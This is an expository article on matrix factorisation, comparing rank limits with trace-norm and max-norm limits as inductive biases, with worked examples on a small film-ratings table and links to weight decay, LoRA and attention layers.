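# Low-rank and low-norm matrix factorisation as inductive biases

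## Linear models written as a product of two matrices

Matrix factorisation means writing a table of numbers as the product of two simpler tables. Statisticians have used it for more than a century to summarise data, and machine-learning researchers use it to predict unmeasured entries. The model is X = UVᵀ, where X is n × m, U is n × k, V is m × k, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. U and V are called the factors of X, and k is the inner dimension. Once k reaches the smaller of n and m, the product can reproduce any n × m table, so the model needs some limit on its factors to make predictions. One can limit k, or leave k free and limit the size of the entries in U and V. The choice also matters for neural networks, where training seems to impose a limit that isn't written into the model.

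Film ratings are the usual example. In the version that Srebro (2004), in *Learning with Matrix Factorizations*, uses, each row of X is a user, each column is a film, and the entry X_ia is how much user i likes film a. The premise is that a small number of influences account for people's preferences. Suppose there are two of them, say a film's amount of action and its amount of romance. Row i of U then holds user i's taste for each, row a of V holds how much of each the film contains, and the rating is taste times content, added up over the factors:

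X_ia = U_i1 V_a1 + U_i2 V_a2 + … + U_ik V_ak

For 1,000 users, 500 films and k = 10, the factors hold 15,000 numbers where the full table holds 500,000.

The names "action" and "romance" are only illustrations. A fitting procedure searches for the k columns that best reproduce the ratings, and those columns need not match any named concept. They are also not unique. For any invertible k by k matrix R, replacing U with UR and V with V(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. For example, U can be multiplied by ten and V divided by ten. Each X therefore has infinitely many pairs of factors, some with large entries and some with small, so the size of X's factors has to mean the size of the smallest pair whose product is X.

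The same product is also a neural network. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) considers a network with one hidden layer whose units output weighted sums of their inputs, with no nonlinearity. Given an input vector x of length n, hidden unit j computes U_1j x_1 + … + U_nj x_n, and output a adds up the hidden values with weights V_a1, …, V_ak. The network therefore computes VUᵀx, which is Xᵀx. If x has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the m outputs are user i's predicted ratings. The hidden layer has k units, so limiting the network's width is the same as limiting the inner dimension.

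### Singular values, rank and norms

Two users with opposite tastes make a table small enough to work by hand.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 1 |
| User 2 | 1 | 5 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (6, 6), which points the same way and is six times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (4, −4), which is four times as long. These two directions are perpendicular, and the matrix stretches every other vector by a factor between 4 and 6. The numbers 6 and 4 are its singular values. Every matrix has such a set of perpendicular directions, but the output usually points in a different direction from the input. Here the directions match because the matrix is symmetric and both stretch factors are positive.

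The singular value decomposition puts all this in one formula, X = PΣQᵀ. The columns of Q are the input directions and those of P the output directions, all of length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. (Most textbooks write U and V for P and Q, but here those letters already name the factors.) The product equals the sum σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the i-th columns of P and Q. For the example table, the term with σ₁ = 6 has 3 in all four cells. The term with σ₂ = 4 has 2 in the cells that pair a user with their favourite film and −2 in the other two. The two terms add up to the 5s and 1s in the table.

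Each piece uses one column of U and one column of V. The rank of a matrix is the smallest inner dimension that lets it be written as UVᵀ, and it equals the number of nonzero singular values. This table has rank 2.

Norms measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, √(25 + 1 + 1 + 25) = √52, or about 7.2. It is also the square root of the sum of squared singular values, √(6² + 4²). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 6. The trace norm is the sum of the singular values, 10, and it measures how small the factors can be.

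Multiplying the table by 100 changes its entries to 500 and 100 and its singular values to 600 and 400. Every norm grows a hundredfold, but the rank is still 2. Capping only the rank therefore does not limit the size of the predictions. If only a norm is capped, the number of factors is still unrestricted.

### The best fit of a given rank

If every entry is known and the misfit is measured by squared error, the best fit of rank k is the truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the k largest pieces of the singular value decomposition and drops the rest. Eckart and Young (1936) proved in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* that no other matrix of rank k comes closer, and that the remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In the example with k = 1, the best fit predicts a 3 for everybody and every film. It misses each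 entry by 2, so the squared error is 16, the square of the dropped singular value, 4.

Srebro derives the result from the factors. Let Y be the known table and J(U, V) the squared error. Wherever the slope of J is zero, two equations hold: (UVᵀ − Y)V = 0 and (VUᵀ − Yᵀ)U = 0. Inserting an invertible matrix R and its inverse between U and Vᵀ leaves their product unchanged, so one can choose V with perpendicular columns of length one and U with perpendicular columns. The first equation then becomes U = YV, and substituting it into the second gives YᵀYV = VΛ with Λ diagonal. The columns of V are therefore input directions from Y's singular value decomposition. Every flat point of J keeps some of Y's pieces and drops the others, and the error is lowest when the largest are kept. At any other selection, one can gradually trade a kept piece for a larger dropped one, and the error falls throughout,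 so the point is a saddle and all local minima of J are global even though J is not convex.

Another convenience is that the best fit of rank k + 1 is the best fit of rank k plus a rank-one matrix. Both properties require a full table in which every entry counts equally. They fail when entries are missing or with most other measures of error, and fitting under a rank limit then becomes hard in general. Squared error is the natural choice when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every cell, because minimising it gives the most likely X.

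### Missing entries and inductive bias

Matrix completion is the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from some observed ones. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the example that Netflix made famous, in which users have rated very few films and the company wants to predict the other ratings. Without further assumptions the task is impossible, because any numbers in the empty cells agree with the known ones. If User 1's rating of Film B is deleted from the table above, the remaining 5, 1 and 5 are compatible with a 0, a 4 or a million.

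An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Capacity is how rich the set of candidate solutions is, which determines how much data the learner needs before a solution that fits the data also predicts well on new data. Neyshabur and colleagues judge a bias by how well the simple solutions it favours match reality, relative to the capacity it allows, and by how hard it is to compute a simple solution that fits the data.

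Limiting a matrix's rank lowers capacity by reducing the number of free parameters. An n by n matrix of rank r has (2n − r)r free parameters (Candès and Recht), compared with n² for an unrestricted one. At rank 10 that is about 20n, a small fraction of n² when n is in the thousands. Limiting the size of the factors does not reduce the number of parameters, and its effect on capacity is harder to see. Srebro and Shraibman (2005) describe both limits through the rows of U and V, each of which describes a single user or film. A rank limit caps the number of entries in each row, while a norm limit allows any number of entries but caps the row's overall size.

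The preferences for few factors and for small factors can complete the half-empty table very differently. With a single factor, the two users' rows must be proportional. User 1 rated Film A five times as high as User 2 did, so User 1's rating of Film B must be 5 × 5 = 25, far above any other rating in the table. If k is unlimited, we can instead choose the missing rating x that makes the factors smallest, which means minimising the trace norm. For a 2 by 2 matrix, (σ₁ + σ₂)² is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, here 51 + x² + 2|25 − x|. Below x = 25 this simplifies to x² − 2x + 101, which is smallest at x = 1. The trace norm is then 10, compared with 26 for the one-factor answer. Setting x = 1 restores the original table, which needs two factors.

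The contrast is unusually stark because of the ratings chosen. If User 1 had given Film A a 3 and User 2 had given the two films a 4 and a 5, both preferences would fill the gap with 3.75. Three ratings also cannot settle which rule describes real audiences better, since that depends on whether a few strong influences or many weak ones shape people's tastes. Neyshabur and colleagues lean towards many weak ones, describing the low-norm model as a realistic one with many factors of limited overall influence.

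### Matrix sensing and multi-task prediction

Matrix completion is a special case of matrix sensing. In matrix sensing, the learner has to recover X from many observations, each a weighted sum of the entries of X with known weights. In completion, each set of weights has a 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, state the general problem as finding the matrix of least rank that satisfies a set of linear equations 𝒜(X) = b, where 𝒜 computes all the weighted sums and b lists their observed values.

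Multi-task prediction also leads to this model. Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola, in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization*, first suppose that U is known. Then each row of U is a list of features for one user, each film is a separate prediction task, and fitting a row of V is ordinary linear prediction from those features. When U is also unknown, the learner has to find features that serve all the tasks at once. This requires many related tasks, because with only one the learner could use the labels themselves as the feature and would learn nothing. A rank limit makes the tasks share a small number of features, while a norm limit allows any number of features as long as the feature vectors and the predictors stay small.

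Often the inputs are known and only the predictors are missing. Candès and Recht treat this case by stacking the weight vectors of K linear classifiers into a matrix W and assuming it has low rank. Each known label then fixes one weighted sum of W's entries, which makes the problem an instance of sensing. The likeness has a limit. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026)

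*Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) attributes the difference between matrix sensing and multi-task learning to the noise, which comes from random measurement matrices in sensing and from each task's random observation vectors in multi-task learning. The two problems therefore need different amounts of data and computation, even though their population likelihoods are the same.

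### Origins

The factor model comes from psychology. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by one common factor, which he identified with intelligence. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, allowed any number of factors and stated that the smallest number that accounts exactly for the correlations is the rank of the correlation matrix. He recognised that the theorem could not be applied directly, because measurement error raises the rank to the number of tests. Psychologists needed a good low-rank approximation instead, and Eckart and Young supplied one two years later for a matrix of people's test scores. The mathematics was older than they knew. Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, traces the decomposition to Eugenio Beltrami in 1873 and Camille Jordan in 1874, and the approximation theorem to Erhard Schmidt's work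 on integral equations in 1907.

Norms were first used as a substitute for rank. In *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001) looked for simple models of engineering systems, where a simpler model corresponds to a matrix of lower rank. Minimising the rank is very hard, so they minimised the sum of the singular values instead. They proved that, among matrices with spectral norm at most one, this sum is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. In 2004 Srebro and colleagues limited the size of the factors for its own sake, with no bound on the inner dimension. They justified this by its link to large-margin classifiers and by bounds on prediction error. A decade later Neyshabur and colleagues compared low rank and low norm as alternative inductive biases, and suggested that in neural networks, too, the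 size of the weights may matter more than the number of hidden units.

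## The trace norm as a norm on the factors

Finding the smallest pair of factors for a given matrix is a minimisation problem, and its value turns out to be the trace norm, the sum of the singular values. In their 2004 paper, Srebro and colleagues gave the result in this form:

‖X‖_tr = min ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F) = min ‖U‖_F ‖V‖_F

‖·‖_tr is the trace norm and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Both minima are over all pairs (U, V) with UVᵀ = X, for any inner dimension k.

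### The smallest factors of a matrix

In the 1 by 1 case, X is a number s and its factors are numbers u and v with uv = s. The penalty ½(u² + v²) equals |s| + ½(|u| − |v|)². It is therefore at least |s|, and it equals |s| exactly when u and v both have absolute value √|s|. For s = 3, the penalty is 5 for the factors 3 and 1, and 3 for the factors √3 and √3.

For a general matrix X, the proof has two halves. One is to find factors U and V with UVᵀ = X for which neither ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F) nor ‖U‖_F‖V‖_F exceeds the trace norm. Take the singular value decomposition X = PΣQᵀ and let U = PΣ^½ and V = QΣ^½. Then UVᵀ = X. The columns of P and Q have length one, so column j of U and column j of V both have squared length σ_j. Hence ‖U‖²_F and ‖V‖²_F both equal the trace norm σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and so do their half-sum and the product ‖U‖_F‖V‖_F.

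The other half is to show that no pair can do better. Let U and V be any factors of X, and keep only the columns of P and Q that belong to nonzero singular values. Then PᵀXQ = Σ, and the trace norm is the sum of the diagonal of Σ. Substituting UVᵀ for X gives a chain of inequalities:

1. ‖X‖_tr = trace of (PᵀU)(QᵀV)ᵀ, which is the sum of the entrywise products of PᵀU and QᵀV.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most ‖PᵀU‖_F ‖QᵀV‖_F.
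3. This is at most ‖U‖_F ‖V‖_F, because P and Q have perpendicular columns of length one and multiplying by Pᵀ or Qᵀ cannot lengthen a vector.
4. The scalar inequality, applied to the two norms, makes this at most ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F).

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) derives the same lower bound from duality, using the fact that the trace norm of X is the largest sum of entrywise products of X and Z over all Z with spectral norm at most one. The chain above uses Z = PQᵀ. The paper also covers tied factors, where X = UUᵀ and ‖U‖²_F equals the trace norm of X, so no minimisation over U is needed.

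For X = diag(3, 1), the factorisation U = X, V = I has penalty ½(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²) = ½(10 + 2) = 6. The balanced factors U = V = diag(√3, 1) have penalty ½(4 + 4) = 4, which is the trace norm of X, 3 + 1. The difference comes entirely from the first columns, which have lengths 3 and 1 in the unbalanced pair and contribute 5 instead of 3. The product form ‖U‖_F‖V‖_F gives √10 × √2 ≈ 4.5 for the unbalanced pair. This is less than 6 because the product does not change when one factor grows and the other shrinks by the same multiple. It is still more than 4 because a single multiple cannot balance both columns at once.

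For the ratings table with 5s and 1s, the balanced factors are again equal, with rows (√3, √2) and (√3, −√2). The squared entries of each factor add up to 10, the trace norm. Rotating the rows of both factors by the same angle changes neither the product nor the sums of squares, so the pair with the smallest total sum of squares is not unique.

### How squared penalties remove singular values

A squared penalty on the factors can produce exact zeros, although squared penalties usually shrink values without eliminating them. When a number s is fitted to a given number y by minimising ½(y − s)² + ½λs², the solution is s = y/(1 + λ), which is zero only when y is zero. If we instead write s = uv and replace the penalty with ½λ(u² + v²), the scalar identity shows that the smallest penalty for a given s is λ|s|. For positive y, the solution is then s = y − λ if y > λ, and zero otherwise.

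The two penalties act differently near zero. Moving s itself a small distance t away from zero improves the fit by about yt and adds only ½λt² to the penalty, so for small enough t the move always lowers the objective. With factors u = v = t, the product is only t², so the fit improves by about yt² while the penalty grows by λt². These shrink at the same rate, so if y is below λ, moving away from zero never lowers the objective.

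The same rule applies to each singular value of a matrix. Suppose Y is a fully known matrix and we minimise ½‖Y − X‖²_F + λ‖X‖_tr over X. Expanding the square gives ½‖Y‖²_F + ½‖X‖²_F − ⟨Y, X⟩, where ⟨Y, X⟩ is the sum of entrywise products. The norms depend only on the singular values of Y and X. By von Neumann's trace inequality, ⟨Y, X⟩ is at most σ₁(Y)σ₁(X) + σ₂(Y)σ₂(X) + …, with equality when X has the same singular vectors as Y. The best X therefore keeps Y's singular vectors, which leaves a separate scalar problem for each singular value σ of Y, with solution max(σ − λ, 0). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives this proof. *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* (2008) calls the operation singular value shrinkage and bases its method for filling in missing entries on it.

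For Y = diag(5, 2, 0.5), the different limits give these fits:

| Limit | Singular values of the fit | Squared error | Trace norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Trace-norm penalty, λ = 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Squared Frobenius penalty on X, λ = 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25 | 7.3 | 3.75 |

The rank limit and the trace-norm penalty keep the same two directions and drop the third. The rank limit leaves the two remaining singular values unchanged, but the penalty subtracts 1 from each, so it fits the large, well-supported part of the table less closely than it could. The rank limit also fixes the number of directions in advance, whereas under the penalty that number depends on how many of the data's singular values exceed λ. If λ is raised to 2, the fitted singular values become (3, 0, 0).

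Both kinds of shrinkage can act directly on a single weight matrix during training. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compares them. A step of ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by 1 − τ, where τ is the learning rate times the penalty's weight, which keeps their proportions the same. An exact trace-norm step subtracts τ from each singular value and sets any below τ to zero. With τ = 0.1, singular values of 5 and 0.2 become 4.5 and 0.18 under weight decay, and 4.9 and 0.1 under the trace-norm step. The paper uses an approximation that takes less computation because it avoids the singular value decomposition, but it can push a very small value past zero.

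They tested this on LLaMA-type language models, measuring effective rank, a smooth measure that is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and equals the full rank when all are equal. In a model with 257 million parameters, a penalty weight of 0.7 lowered the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no penalty, and validation loss rose by 1.10%. They had to add the trace norm explicitly because each weight matrix was a single matrix rather than a product of two factors that could share its singular values.

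### Weight decay on two layers

When a model does contain a product of two matrices, ordinary weight decay on both of them is enough. Let L be any loss that depends on the factors only through UVᵀ. Then

min over U, V of L(UVᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F) = min over X with rank at most k of L(X) + λ‖X‖_tr

This follows from doing the minimisation in two stages. The first stage fixes the product X and minimises the penalty over its factors. The loss depends only on X, so it does not change, and by the identity the smallest penalty is λ‖X‖_tr. The second stage minimises the loss plus this penalty over X. The argument holds even if L is not convex or the table is incomplete. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the left-hand side is training with weight decay, so penalising the individual weights amounts to penalising the trace norm of the map from inputs to outputs. *An Overview of Low-Rank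 Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for products of any length, in which extra factors make the penalty on small singular values even harsher.

The factors are balanced at every stationary point of the penalised objective, not only at the minimum. Write G for the gradient of L with respect to X. At a stationary point, GV + λU = 0 and GᵀU + λV = 0. Multiplying the first equation by Uᵀ and the second by Vᵀ gives λUᵀU = −UᵀGV and λVᵀV = −VᵀGᵀU. The two right-hand sides are transposes of each other and UᵀU is symmetric, so UᵀU = VᵀV. After a suitable rotation, the columns of U are perpendicular, as are those of V, and matching columns have equal length. This is the split of the singular value decomposition used in the proof. The penalty at every stationary point therefore equals λ times the trace norm of the product, even if the product is a poor solution.

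The right-hand side still limits the rank, because factors with k columns cannot produce a matrix of rank higher than k. This limit does not change the minimum if k is at least the rank of some solution to the trace-norm problem, as Recht and colleagues proved for the case in which X must match the observations exactly. In the example with λ = 1, the solution is (4, 1, 0), so k = 2 is enough, and k = 50 would give the same product with 48 more columns than needed. With k = 1, the best solution is (4, 0, 0). The solution's rank is rarely known beforehand, but the smaller of n and m is always a large enough k.

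This result concerns the global minimum, but training might stop elsewhere. Ouyang, Pong and Yue (2025), in *Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization*, asked how large k must be before every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature in any direction is a global minimum. They consider losses whose curvature in X is bounded above and below, and let κ be the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. Full-size k is always enough for such losses. A smaller k must be at least the solution's rank r and, provided k + r does not exceed the smaller side of the matrix, also greater than r(κ − 1)²/4. At κ = 5 that means more than four times the rank. The bound is tight for the class as a whole, since for any k that violates it they construct a quadratic loss with a stopping point that is not a global minimum. Matrix completion lies outside these assumptions, since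 changing the prediction in an empty cell does not change the loss.

Some practical training methods limit both rank and norm. LoRA adapts a large language model by freezing its weight matrices and adding to each a product of two thin trainable factors. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) notes that weight decay on those factors is equivalent to a trace-norm penalty on their product under a cap on rank. If the best update under the trace-norm penalty alone has a rank below the cap, the cap does not raise the minimum of the penalised objective.

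Full-size language models also multiply weight matrices in their attention layers, which compute how strongly each position in a text should draw on the others. These layers multiply a key matrix by a query matrix, and a value matrix by a projection matrix. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay on the separate matrices reduces the rank of both products, and that this reduction can damage a language model's performance. But in the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found attention matrices of nearly full rank at the default strength of weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the key–query product, but the value–projection product stayed close to full rank even at a strength of 1.0.

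The equivalence is also inexact under AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. For plain gradient descent, weight decay and a squared penalty are the same up to a rescaling. AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately and applies the decay outside that rescaling, and Andriianov and colleagues point out that decay and penalty then no longer match. The trace norm is still a good guide to the direction in which weight decay pushes a product of two matrices, but it no longer describes the objective exactly.

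### A convex set made from rank-one matrices

The identity gives a short proof that the trace norm is convex. Let X₁ = U₁V₁ᵀ and X₂ = U₂V₂ᵀ, where each pair of factors minimises the penalty ½(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²). Placing U₁ beside U₂, and V₁ beside V₂, gives two wider factors whose product is X₁ + X₂ and whose penalty is the sum of the two minimum penalties. So the trace norm of a sum is at most the sum of the trace norms. Since multiplying a matrix by c also multiplies its trace norm by |c|, the trace norm is convex.

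The argument works only if the factors can have the extra columns, which a rank limit rules out. The set of matrices of rank at most 1, for example, is not convex, because diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1 but the matrix halfway between them has rank 2. Minimising a convex loss over matrices of bounded trace norm is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. This is the practical advantage of a norm limit, since the same loss generally has local minima that are not global over matrices of bounded rank.

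Srebro also describes the matrices with trace norm at most 1 as exactly the weighted averages of matrices uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Any such average has trace norm at most 1, because each uvᵀ has trace norm 1 and the trace norm is convex. Conversely, if a matrix has trace norm 1, its singular value decomposition σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … is such an average, because the singular values are non-negative and add up to 1. A matrix with a smaller trace norm also needs terms that cancel, such as uvᵀ and −uvᵀ. For example, diag(3, 1) divided by its trace norm, 4, is three quarters of diag(1, 0) plus one quarter of diag(0, 1).

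A cap on the trace norm therefore limits the total weight of a matrix's rank-one pieces, but not their number. A matrix with two pieces of weight 5 has the same trace norm as one with a hundred pieces of weight 0.1.

*Low-Rank Inducing Norms with Optimality Interpretations* (2016) studies the norms obtained by building the set from matrices of rank at most r whose size, by some chosen norm, is at most 1, together with all their weighted averages. The trace norm is the case r = 1. Someone who firmly believes that a table has rank 5 could start from matrices of rank at most 5 instead and get a different convex constraint, which suggests that the trace norm is not tailored to any particular rank.

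### Features and margins

Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola came to the trace norm from the multi-task view, in which each film is a separate prediction task once U is fixed. Suppose the labels Y_ia are +1 where user i likes film a and −1 where they do not. With a penalty on the factors, the task for film a becomes:

minimise over V_a: the sum of loss(U_i · V_a, Y_ia) over the users i who rated film a, plus (λ/2)|V_a|²

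Here U_i is the row of U for user i and V_a the row of V for film a. The last term penalises the length of the weight vector. With squared error, the problem is ridge regression. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Y_ia X_ia), it is a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the two groups by the widest possible gap.

If every prediction must have the right sign and a size of at least 1, the nearest user is at least 1/|V_a| from the dividing plane, so a shorter weight vector V_a means a wider margin. Fixing the margin and minimising the norm is equivalent to fixing the norm and maximising the margin. Support vector machines often work in spaces with infinitely many features, where only the length of the weight vector constrains them. Srebro and colleagues apply the same idea to factorisation, leaving k unbounded and relying on the norm to constrain the model.

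When U is learned as well, the margins have to be wide for many films at once. The two factors play symmetrical roles, so one can equally treat the films as having the features and the users as the predictors. For a new user with a few ratings, training a single support vector machine with V fixed gives that user's row of U without refitting the whole model.

As with infinitely many features, the observed labels can always be matched if the norm is allowed to be large enough. Let S be the set of observed cells. The matrix with the labels in those cells and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm √|S| and rank at most n. A matrix's trace norm is at most its Frobenius norm times the square root of its rank, so a trace norm of √(n|S|) is always enough to give every observed label a margin of 1. Good predictions depend on finding a matrix that fits the labels with a much smaller trace norm.

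The trace norm limits the lengths of the rows only on average, because ‖U‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of all the users' rows. One user with unusual tastes can have a very long row if the others have short ones. The max-norm, which the same paper also introduces to machine learning, limits the length of every row.

### The trace norm as a stand-in for rank

None of this involves minimising rank, and Srebro and his co-authors wrote that they justify the trace norm "directly". The older justification starts from rank and uses the theorem of Fazel, Hindi and Boyd that the trace norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank on matrices with spectral norm at most one.

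If no singular value of X exceeds 1, their sum is at most the number of nonzero ones, so the trace norm is at most the rank. No convex function that stays at or below the rank everywhere on this set of matrices can exceed the trace norm. To see why, suppose we independently keep each piece pᵢqᵢᵀ of the singular value decomposition of X, with coefficient 1, with probability σᵢ, and otherwise drop it. The average outcome is X, and the average rank is σ₁ + σ₂ + …, which is the trace norm of X. The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values, so its value at X is at most this average rank. For diag(0.5, 0.5), the four equally likely outcomes have ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average to 1, the trace norm.

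Fazel and her co-authors proved it differently, by taking the conjugate of the rank function twice, which gives the largest convex function below it. *Self-consistent tomography of the state-measurement Gram matrix* (2012) gives their calculation for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. The first conjugate at a matrix Z is the sum of the amounts by which the eigenvalues of Z exceed 1, with smaller eigenvalues ignored. This is the thresholding from the shrinkage rule, with λ replaced by 1, the contribution of one unit of rank.

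On matrices with spectral norm at most M, the best convex lower bound on rank is ‖X‖_tr/M. This result supports less than people sometimes claim, because it depends on the bound M, and the right M for a given problem is seldom known. Without a bound on the spectral norm, the best convex lower bound is the constant zero. Any matrix X is a weighted average of the zero matrix, with weight 0.99, and 100X, with weight 0.01, so the weighted average of their ranks is a hundredth of the rank of X. Larger multiples of X bring this average as close to zero as we like.

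Recht and colleagues use this to bound the least rank. Let X₀ be the matrix of least rank that fits the observations, M its spectral norm, and X* the fitting matrix of least trace norm. Then ‖X*‖_tr/M ≤ rank of X₀ ≤ rank of X*. For the half-empty ratings table, the least-rank completion has spectral norm 26 and the least trace norm is 10. The bound is therefore 10/26 ≤ 1 ≤ 2, and its lower end gives almost no information.

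The result also does not show that a trace-norm penalty is the best convex replacement for a rank limit once there are data to fit. *Convex envelopes for fixed rank approximation* (2016) derives the largest convex function below the whole objective, including both the rank limit and the squared error. For a limit of rank 1, this function adds ‖X‖²_tr − ‖X‖²_F to the squared error. The added term is zero for every matrix of rank 1, however large, so it does not shrink a rank-1 solution. For the data matrix Y = diag(5, 2, 0.5), the function's minimum is at diag(5, 0, 0), the same as the truncated singular value decomposition. An ordinary trace-norm penalty needs λ of at least 2 to remove the second singular value, which reduces the first from 5 to 3 or less.

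The loss of 2 is part of the right answer, (3, 0, 0), if the aim was small factors. If the aim was instead a matrix of rank 1, the shrinkage is a side effect, and one might reasonably refit the surviving direction without a penalty. The envelope argument also doesn't establish that, when a low-rank matrix generated the data, the matrix with the smallest trace norm is that matrix. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo needed separate conditions on the measurements to prove that it is.

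## Other factor norms: the max-norm and longer products

Measuring the factors by the sum of their squared entries gives the trace norm, and other measures give other biases on X. If we measure each factor by its longest row, we get the max-norm. If we keep the sum of squared entries but multiply more than two matrices, we get a family of penalties that runs from the trace norm to the rank.

### A limit on every row

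The max-norm of X is the smallest possible product of the largest row length of U and the largest row length of V:

‖X‖_max = min (maxᵢ |U_i|)(maxₐ |V_a|)

U_i and V_a are again the rows for user i and film a, and the minimum is over all pairs with UVᵀ = X, for any inner dimension. We can multiply U by a constant and divide V by it, so the two largest lengths can always be equal. Foygel, Srebro and Salakhutdinov (2012), in *Matrix reconstruction with the local max norm*, use this to put the two norms side by side:

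‖X‖_tr/√(nm) = min ½(average of |U_i|² + average of |V_a|²)

‖X‖_max = min ½(largest |U_i|² + largest |V_a|²)

The trace norm divided by √(nm) is at most the max-norm, because an average never exceeds the maximum. To prove this directly from the product form, take factors U and V that attain the max-norm, and let their longest rows have lengths a and b, so the max-norm is ab. U has n rows, so ‖U‖_F ≤ a√n, and likewise ‖V‖_F ≤ b√m. The trace norm is at most ‖U‖_F‖V‖_F, which is at most ab√(nm).

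Every entry of X is an inner product U_i · V_a, whose absolute value is at most the product of the two row lengths. The max-norm is therefore at least the largest absolute entry of X, and any factors U and V whose longest row lengths multiply to exactly that value are optimal.

| 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | Rank | Trace norm | Trace norm/√(nm) | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
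| One entry of 1,000, the rest 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix and a matrix of the same size whose only nonzero entry is 1,000 both have trace norm 1,000, but their max-norms are 1 and 1,000. The identity is the product of two identity matrices, whose rows all have length 1, and its max-norm cannot be lower than its largest entry, which is 1. The other matrix needs only one nonzero row in each factor, but that row has length √1,000. The squared row lengths in each factor add up to 1,000 in both cases, but the total is spread evenly over the rows for the identity and concentrated in one row for the other matrix. The identity has the lower max-norm but the higher rank, 1,000 compared with 1.

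In the half-empty ratings table, User 1 rated Film A 5, and User 2 rated Film A 1 and Film B 5. Minimising either the trace norm or the max-norm fills the missing cell with 1. The max-norm is at least 5 because the table contains a 5, and filling the cell with 1 reaches that bound because the balanced factors then have rows of length √5. Any factorisation that reaches 5 must make each user's row parallel to the row of the film they rated 5 and, after rescaling, equal to it. User 1's rating of Film B is then the same dot product as User 2's rating of Film A, which is 1.

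In *Matrix Completion via Max-Norm Constrained Optimization*, Cai and Zhou (2013) show that a matrix's max-norm is at most the square root of its rank times its largest absolute entry. A rank-4 matrix with entries between −5 and 5 thus has max-norm at most 10. A small max-norm doesn't imply low rank, however, since the identity matrix has max-norm 1 and full rank.

Foygel and her co-authors also define norms between the scaled trace norm and the max-norm, by averaging the squared lengths of only the longest rows of each factor. Averaging over all rows gives the scaled trace norm, and using only the single longest row gives the max-norm.

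### Points and separating planes

The max-norm has a geometric meaning when the entries to predict are likes and dislikes, Y_ia = +1 or −1. Suppose X has max-norm M, and every prediction has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. We can rescale the factors so that the longest row of U has length 1 and the longest row of V has length M. Each user is then a point U_i in the unit ball. Each film defines a plane through the centre, perpendicular to V_a, with the users who like the film on one side and those who dislike it on the other. The distance from a user to the plane is |U_i · V_a|/|V_a|, which is at least 1/M.

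The converse also holds, because scaling every V_a to length M turns any arrangement with margin 1/M into suitable factors. So the widest margin possible for all users and films at once is 1 divided by the smallest max-norm that fits the labels. Srebro and Shraibman allow the ball to have any dimension.

For example, suppose each of n users likes a different film and dislikes all the others. Each user's row has √(2/3) in a private coordinate and √(1/3) in a shared one, so its length is 1. The row for the film that user likes has 3√(2/3) in the same private coordinate and −3√(1/3) in the shared one, so its length is 3. The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 for the film the user likes and −1 for every other film. The margin is 1/3 for any n.

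In the worst case, the margin shrinks as the table grows. Any n by n table of ±1s can be factored as itself times the identity. The table's rows have length √n and the identity's have length 1, so the max-norm is at most √n. A margin of 1/√n is therefore always possible, which is one thousandth for a million users.

### Averages of sign matrices

The matrices with trace norm at most 1 are the weighted averages of matrices uvᵀ, where u and v have length one. Up to a constant factor, the matrices with max-norm at most 1 are the weighted averages of rank-one sign matrices stᵀ, where every entry of s and t is +1 or −1. Each sign matrix splits the users into two groups and the films into two groups, with +1 where the user's group matches the film's group and −1 elsewhere.

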